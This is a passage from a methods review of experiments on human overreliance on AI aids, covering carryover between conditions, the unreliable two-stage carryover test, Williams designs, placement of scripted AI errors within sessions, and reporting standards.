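With fewer than about 117 participants, the pooled estimate is closer to the truth on average than the estimate from the first period alone, despite its 4-point bias. With more participants, the first-period estimate is closer. But researchers don't know the bias in advance, and the confidence interval around the pooled estimate doesn't account for it.

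Survey research provides good evidence on the size of the bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 people and varied the design. Measuring people more than once made the effects slightly smaller, but they concluded that the gain in precision usually outweighs this bias.

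The bias may be larger in reliance experiments. Three of the six experiments asked the same people different versions of a survey question, such as whether they supported spending on "welfare" and whether they supported spending on "assistance to the poor". Answering one version probably teaches people much less than 20 trials with an unreliable aid.

Greenwald replied to Poulton that between-subjects designs are not free of context either. Someone who uses a single aid for an hour forms expectations from that aid alone and has no prompt to consider whether another would be better. Using two aids in turn makes the differences between them more noticeable, which can lead participants to guess what the researchers are testing. Greenwald called this sensitisation and suggested disguising the differences where possible.

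Greenwald recommended weighing these problems against how people encounter the conditions in everyday life. People often see persuasive messages from several sources close together, so a within-subjects experiment on source credibility may be more realistic. Few patients try several therapies for a phobia in close succession, so a comparison of therapies should give each patient only one.

The same reasoning applies to aids. A hospital choosing a diagnostic program for staff who have never used one needs to know the difference for new users, −10 in the example. Results from people who have used both aids may be more relevant to an office where people already switch between assistants. The pooled figure of −6 suits neither workplace because it averages over people with and without experience of another aid.

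### Whether a break or a new aid clears away trust

Medical researchers try to prevent carryover with a washout period, a gap between treatments long enough for the first to wear off. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, a critique of the standard textbook analysis of two-treatment crossover trials, Senn argued that adequate washout is the only defence against carryover.

For a drug, researchers can estimate the necessary gap between conditions from how quickly the body eliminates it, but nobody has a comparable figure for trust. Greenwald noted that separating conditions in time helps only if their effects are not permanent, and what people learn about an aid may last a long time. In Nkusi and colleagues' driving study, much of the trust people gained lasted through gaps of one or two days, so a ten-minute break between two aids is unlikely to remove much.

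Experience with the second aid may reduce carryover more than the passage of time does. If trust moves a fifth of the way toward each new result, only 11% of any difference in starting trust remains after ten trials. Researchers could then remove most of the carryover by leaving out the first ten trials of each period. At the slower rate that Yang and colleagues' data suggested, 60% of the difference would remain after ten trials and 36% after 20. Extra trials would also do little to reduce carryover in people who had stopped looking at the advice.

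The evidence suggests that people only partly treat a second aid as unrelated to the first, so telling them that it is new should help only partly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the tasks. Each extra 10 points in people's rating of its accuracy at the end of one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next.

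A change of task therefore seems to remove more than half of the difference in expectations, but not all of it. Some of the remaining difference could arise because people who think well of AI in general give higher estimates throughout. The remaining difference matters for behaviour because participants' beliefs about the system's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output. They also revised those beliefs at only about half the rate of an ideal statistical reasoner, so an inaccurate starting estimate would take longer to correct.

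Those participants knew that they were using the same system. Distrust can also spread to systems that people know to be different. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments on whether attitudes to one AI system spread to AI systems in general. According to Biswas and colleagues, people generalised their distrust more after seeing an AI behave harmfully than after seeing a human do so. Those were moral judgements, though, and someone who disapproves of an assistant's conduct can still follow its advice on a diagnosis.

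People distinguish to some extent between types of question and between versions of a system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), a system gave confidently wrong answers to only one type of question, either trivia or mathematics. Trust in its answers then differed between the two types, so the distrust did not spread fully. After Pesenti and colleagues announced an update to their face detector, the old version's record made little difference to how far people agreed with the new one.

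A new name and a new task for the second aid would probably reduce carryover, but researchers should not count on either to eliminate it. Asking people how accurate they expect the second aid to be, before its first recommendation, would show whether the first aid had changed their expectations. It would not show whether their habits had also returned to normal. In Sanchez's deer-alarm experiment, habits lagged behind trust. Senn writes in *The AB/BA crossover* that measurements taken before each treatment do not solve the problem of carryover in medical trials either.

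### Why testing for carryover first is unsafe

In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that testing for carryover before choosing which data to use makes the analysis less reliable. Medical statisticians call this the two-stage procedure, and it had been standard textbook advice for years. The researcher pools the two periods if the carryover test is not significant and uses only the first period if it is.

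The test compares the two groups' totals over both periods. In the example, people who start with A score 60 + 62 = 122, and people who start with B score 70 + 60 = 130. Each group has used both aids, so the 8-point difference comes from unequal carryover. But some people follow wrong advice far more often than others, so the totals also depend on who is in each group, which makes the test weak.

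With 100 participants and the same variation as before, the test would have about a 24% chance of detecting the 8-point gap, even at the lenient 10% significance level statisticians commonly used for it. Raising that chance to 80% at the usual 5% level would take about 920 people, whereas about 200 would be enough to detect the 10-point difference between the aids from the first period alone. Liu and Zhang prove that the carryover test typically needs the larger sample when people's scores are positively correlated and the carryover gap is no larger than the effect. A study large enough to test for carryover reliably therefore seldom needs the second period to compare the aids.

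The other problem arises when the test is significant. Suppose there is no carryover and no difference between the aids, but chance puts more gullible people in the group that starts with B. Their totals are higher, so the test appears to detect carryover. The researcher then discards the second period and compares the two groups in the first, where the same gullible people make B look worse. The pooled analysis would have avoided this mistake because it compares each person with themselves.

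Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no carryover and no difference between the treatments. At the 5% level, about 50 trials should have shown a false difference, but the two-stage procedure produced 91. This procedure tests for carryover and, if the test is significant, compares the treatments using only the first period. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and the first-period comparison was also significant in 48 of those. A researcher who switched to this supposedly safer comparison would therefore have had almost a 50% chance of a false result.

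Confidence intervals also become less reliable. Using figures from the survey experiment with 453 people, Liu and Zhang calculated that a nominal 95% interval after a two-stage analysis would contain the true effect 92% of the time without a carryover gap, but as little as 43% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points on a three-point scale.

Some trials still use the procedure. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a trial of a dementia drug, used data from only the first period for a calculation test that showed significant carryover, and from both periods for tests that did not. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, was still urging researchers to abandon the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

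Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers justify equal carryover from what they know about the conditions, then report how large a gap would overturn their conclusion. If *t* is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error, the smallest gap that would make a significant result non-significant at the 5% level is:

smallest gap = 2(1 − 1.96/|*t*|) × pooled estimate

With 100 participants, the example's pooled estimate of −6 has a standard error of 2.5, so *t* is −2.4 and the smallest gap is about −2.2 points. The result would lose its significance if using B first lowered later overreliance on A by just 2.2 points more than using A first lowered later overreliance on B. In the example, carryover runs the other way, so the conclusion that people over-rely less on A still holds, even though the estimated size of the difference is wrong.

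In eight papers reporting survey experiments that Liu and Zhang examined, the estimated gap averaged about 0.35 times the pooled effect, well below the average of 1.17 times that would have overturned the results. The gap in the example is larger, at 1.33 times the pooled effect. Researchers could estimate this gap for reliance experiments from existing studies that used both orders, if the data record which aid each participant used first.

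## Assigning errors and cases to positions

Counterbalancing two aids takes only two orders. Four aids have 24 possible orders, so an experiment with 40 participants would average fewer than two participants per order. Researchers therefore often use a smaller set of orders. They face a similar problem within a session when deciding which trials get the scripted errors and which cases participants see on those trials.

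### Latin squares and Williams designs

A Latin square is the simplest set of orders in which every condition takes every position once. The table shows two Latin squares for four conditions, and the one on the right is also a Williams design.

| Group | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | ABDC |
| 2 | BCDA | BCAD |
| 3 | CDAB | CDBA |
| 4 | DABC | DACB |

In the simple square, B directly follows A in three orders and never comes directly after C or D. If using A changes how people treat the next aid, the change affects only B. In the Williams design, each condition directly follows every other condition exactly once.

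Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed that making each condition immediately follow every other equally often takes as many orders as there are conditions when that number is even, and twice as many when it is odd. Three conditions therefore need six orders. A Latin square for three conditions has either the orders ABC, BCA and CAB or the orders ACB, BAC and CBA. In the first set, B follows A twice but A never follows B, and the second set reverses this. Using both sets makes each condition follow every other twice.

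Statisticians call such designs balanced for first-order carryover. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* defines this as each treatment following every other treatment equally often. Such a design does not make the carryover effects themselves equal, though the phrase is easy to misread that way. Suppose that overreliance is 60% with A and 70% with each of the other aids, and that using A lowers overreliance on the next aid by 8 percentage points. The table shows the averages each design would give.

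| Aid | No carryover | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 64% | 68% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| D | 70% | 70% | 68% |

The simple square makes B look better than C and D, although the three are equally good. The Williams design avoids this by spreading A's influence evenly over all three. But A never follows itself, so it doesn't benefit from its own influence, and its advantage shrinks from 10 points to 8.

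Williams wanted researchers to be able to estimate such effects and adjust for them, which they can do only if the analysis includes the previous condition. Reed notes that most of the literature on crossover designs assumes carryover lasts for a single period. That assumption is doubtful for trust, and the four orders above balance only the immediately preceding condition. For example, C never comes two places after A. Williams also described designs that balance all earlier conditions, but these require 12 orders for four conditions.

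### Orders in recent studies

Wootton, Bromley and Setlur (2026), in *PTOLEMY*, compared three interfaces for exploring data. Their study shows how much a small experiment can balance, though it was not about reliance. They assigned two of their 12 participants to each of the six possible orders, so each interface appeared four times in each position. They also rotated three datasets so that no interface always came with the same one. The balance is fragile at this size, because leaving one person out of their measure of how widely people explored left one of the six orders with only one person.

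Larger studies can use every possible order. In *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were toxic. Each person received four kinds of help, each for a block of seven conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the 24 possible block orders and included the block's position in their preregistered analysis. Accuracy hardly changed from block to block.

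Guo and colleagues also report that the advantage of their best condition was stable across all four positions. However, their statistical model had no interaction between condition and position, so it would have predicted roughly the same advantage in every position whatever the data. The model also left out the previous condition. Because the experiment used all 24 orders, they could have added both terms.

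### A baseline that always comes first

Some researchers choose not to counterbalance. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people negotiate a rental agreement with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues, such as the deposit or the utilities. Each person negotiated four times without help and then four times with a display that estimated which terms the landlord would accept. They counterbalanced the number of issues but not the display. They argued that people who had seen the display could not return to a true baseline state of mind, and that users normally encounter a basic system before an advanced one.

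The problem raised in the first argument is real, because carryover from the display to the baseline would probably be larger than carryover in the other direction. But the fixed order gives all the benefit of practice to the display. By the time participants saw it, they had completed a training scenario and four negotiations against the same landlord. They had probably also learned something about the landlord's hidden preferences. The eight negotiations drew 32 issues from a pool of 16, so at least 16 were repeats, and the published payoff tables suggest that the landlord's preferences on each issue stayed the same.

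Parmar and Silpasuwanchai checked for order effects by comparing groups that had been given the numbers of issues in different orders, and found that total payoffs did not differ significantly (p = 0.667). This comparison cannot rule out a practice effect, because practice that helps everyone raises every group's total. No other check on these data could separate the effect of practice from that of the display either, because nobody used the display first. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that learning or fatigue may have affected the second half.

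The results offer some support for the display. It brought agreements 12.4 payoff units closer to the most efficient ones when there were seven issues but made almost no difference when there was one, whereas general familiarity with the task would probably have helped a little in all the negotiations. However, the easy negotiations left less room for improvement, and remembering the landlord's preferences would help most when there were many to track.

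A control group would have answered the researchers' objection to counterbalancing. Half of the participants could have done a second block without the display and half with it. Nobody would then have done a baseline task after seeing the display, and both groups would have had the same practice. This design also fits the argument about how people adopt technology, because it measures what the display adds for people who already know the basic system.

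### Four ways to place errors in a session

Within a session, researchers have to assign both the errors and the cases. The table compares four ways of doing so.

| Scheme | Where errors fall | Position separated from case? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | Same trials for everyone | No |
| Fresh randomisation | Different for each person | Yes, on average |
| Randomisation with limits | Different for each person, within rules | Yes, on average |
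| Rotation | Trials the researcher chooses | Yes, by design |

A fixed order gives all participants the same experience, which is useful for comparing them. Researchers who stage a run of correct advice before a critical error also fix at least the position of that error. The drawback of a fixed order is that each position always holds the same case, so the effects of position and case can't be separated.

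Suppose everyone gets wrong advice on trials 3 and 9. The case on trial 3 is hard, and 70% of people follow the wrong advice. The case on trial 9 is easier, and 40% do. Overreliance would seem to fall by 30 percentage points over the session, even if position had no effect. If half the participants saw the two cases in the opposite order, both trials would average 55%, and the false decline would disappear.

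Cases can easily differ enough in difficulty to cause this problem. Guo and colleagues estimated that someone who is right about half the time on a conversation of average difficulty would be right 38% of the time on one a standard deviation harder and 62% of the time on one a standard deviation easier. People's baseline accuracy varied only about a fifth as much.

Using two fixed orders may not help if the same kinds of cases get bad advice in both. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played a series of games with advice from AI agents. Well-trained agents advised on the medium and hard games, and poorly trained ones on the easy games. The researchers varied when the hard games came, but bad advice always came with an easy game. If participants followed bad advice less, the reason could be that it was bad or that they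 needed less help.

Shuffling the cases also cannot separate the effect of a condition from the effect of its position if the condition always comes at the same point in the session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a test in which people judged health claims with an AI's help on the first four trials and without it on the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. The claims came in random order, so hard claims at the end do not explain the drop. But the trials without help always came later, and the paper acknowledges that shuffling the claims does not remove this confound.

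### What free randomisation does

Randomising the errors separately for each person breaks the link between position and case, provided the cases are shuffled independently. It also produces sequences that people may not expect, because errors often fall next to each other. Three errors can fall among ten trials in 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 ways. In 56 of these, no two errors are adjacent, because there are 56 ways to choose three of the eight gaps around the seven correct trials. At least two errors are adjacent in the other 64 (53%), so an experimenter who doesn't restrict the order should expect more than half of the participants to see consecutive errors.

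The first error also tends to come early, so most people would see one before they had any long run of good advice. Three errors divide the seven correct trials into four runs of equal average length, so an average of 7/4 = 1.75 correct trials come before the first error. The first error therefore falls on trial 2.75 on average, and on trial 1 for 30% of participants.

This is acceptable when placement is only a nuisance, but it is a poor way to study placement. Among 100 participants, only about eight would have all three errors in the first half of the session, and about eight would have all three in the second half. The rest would have errors in both halves, so their results would be of little use for comparing early with late errors.

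### Randomisation with limits

Researchers can rule out arrangements they do not want. Chen and colleagues made the first five of 20 suggestions correct, which left 28% of the possible arrangements of their four errors. If they placed the errors at random among the other 15 trials, the first error came on trial 8.2 on average, compared with 4.2 without the rule.

Rules about where errors may fall can make their sequence predictable. Suppose an experimenter with ten trials and three errors allows no error on the first two trials and no two errors in a row. Only 20 of the 120 possible arrangements remain. Ten of these have an error on trial 3, and ten have one on trial 10, while each trial in between has an error in only six or seven of the 20. An observant participant might also notice that the aid is never wrong twice in a row.

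The rule against adjacent errors also prevents the researcher from measuring overreliance immediately after an error, when it may change most, because the next trial always has correct advice. It would be better to decide how many participants should get adjacent errors and assign that many.

### Rotating cases through the error positions

With rotation, the researcher chooses the error positions and moves the cases through them. The Williams design above works for this if its letters stand for cases and its rows for four lists (ten cases would need ten lists). A group that gets wrong advice on trial 2 gets it on case B, C, D or A, depending on the list, and a group that gets it on trial 4 gets it on case C, D, A or B. If each group has equal numbers of participants on each list, both groups get wrong advice equally often on every case, so a difference between them cannot come from one group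 having harder cases for its errors.

Rotation works best with scripted errors because the researcher has to write both right and wrong advice for each case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), participants assessed three patient cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers spread 45 patients evenly over the first three positions. For the other six, they drew three patients from 23 for whom the model had made some wrong predictions and three from 22 for whom all its predictions were accurate, and showed them in random order. This kept cases from being tied to positions, but the errors still occurred only for the 23 patients, who may have been harder to assess with or without AI.

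*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the position of an error deserves this much care. Its 48 participants supervised a simulated AI agent that carried out tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart. In one format they checked the agent's work at points along the way, and in the other only at the end. Each participant used both formats on three kinds of task, and a Williams design set the order of the tasks. The agent's error came at an early, middle or late step, at the same point in both formats of a given task.

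Checking along the way reduced the average time by 13.5%, but the effect depended on where the error was. It saved about 29% for early errors and 2% for middle ones, but added 4.5% for late ones. This makes sense because catching an early mistake saves the agent from redoing many later steps. If every error had been late, checking only at the end would have appeared faster.

Error position was partly confounded with task, though. The shopping tasks were too short for a middle position, so middle errors occurred only in image editing and a cooking game. Image editing had the smallest saving of the three tasks (7.5%), which may partly explain why checking along the way helped so little with middle errors.

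Zhou and colleagues also gave each participant one error-free trial so that people would not assume every trial contained an error. The other six trials all had errors, so people still had good reason to expect one. The two versions of a task came back to back with the error at the same point, so someone who found an early error in the first could have known where to look in the second. The researchers balanced which format came first, but this cancels the advantage only if people learn equally from both formats.

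### Practice trials

Participants usually complete practice trials before the trials that researchers count, and they begin forming an opinion of the aid then. For the user from earlier sections who keeps an exact tally, an error on the first trial lowered the estimate of the aid's accuracy by 13 points. After five correct recommendations during practice, the same error would lower it by eight points. A paper that does not report the practice trials would describe both as an error on trial 1.

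Practice can also make participants more familiar with one adviser than another. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts with advice from a company's AI, a personal AI, a human expert or both AIs. Before the main rounds, they practised first without advice, then with the company's AI, and finally with both AIs, but never with the human expert. A difference in reliance between the expert and the AIs could partly reflect this difference in familiarity.

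Opening trials that count can have a similar effect. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared an AI that gave advice on all eight tasks with one that gave none on two of them. Everyone received appropriate advice on the first two tasks. This treats both groups equally, but the results apply to people who have already received good advice from the AI, and might differ for someone who gets no advice the first time they ask.

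In a study of error placement, the safest practice trials include no advice. Participants can practise the task without the aid and learn the advice screen from a labelled picture. If they need to practise with the aid, researchers should script the practice advice as carefully as the advice in the main trials and count it as part of the sequence.

### What a paper should report

Phrases such as "we randomised the order" leave out most of what a reader needs to know. Chen and colleagues describe five rounds, one of them without AI, but report permuting only four conditions. Readers cannot tell whether the round without AI had a fixed position, which matters because people may carry what they learned from the AI into a later round without it.

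The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row for every trial that each participant saw, including practice. It might begin like this for one participant:

| Participant | Order of aids | Block | Trial | Aid | Case | Advice | Correct answer | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | BCAD | Practice | 1 | B | 31 | Yes | Yes | Shown |
| 17 | BCAD | 1 | 1 | B | 14 | No | No | Shown |
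| 17 | BCAD | 1 | 2 | B | 6 | Yes | No | Shown |

Readers can use these rows to work out when the first error came, how long a run of correct advice preceded it, which errors were adjacent and which aid the person had used before. If the rows also include the participant's first and final answers, readers can calculate switch rates. The file should record the advice that people received as well as the script, because a language model may not follow its instructions. The code that generates the sequences is useful to include, but it cannot replace the file because it does not record who dropped out or when a program failed.

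The paper itself should state the rule for placing errors, including any limits, and whether each case could appear with either right or wrong advice. It should also report how many people were assigned to each order and how many remained in the analysis, because exclusions can leave the orders unbalanced. Other researchers also need the cases and the wording of the advice. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai added their full payoff tables and the AI's prompts to a later version of their paper after requests from people who wanted to replicate the study.
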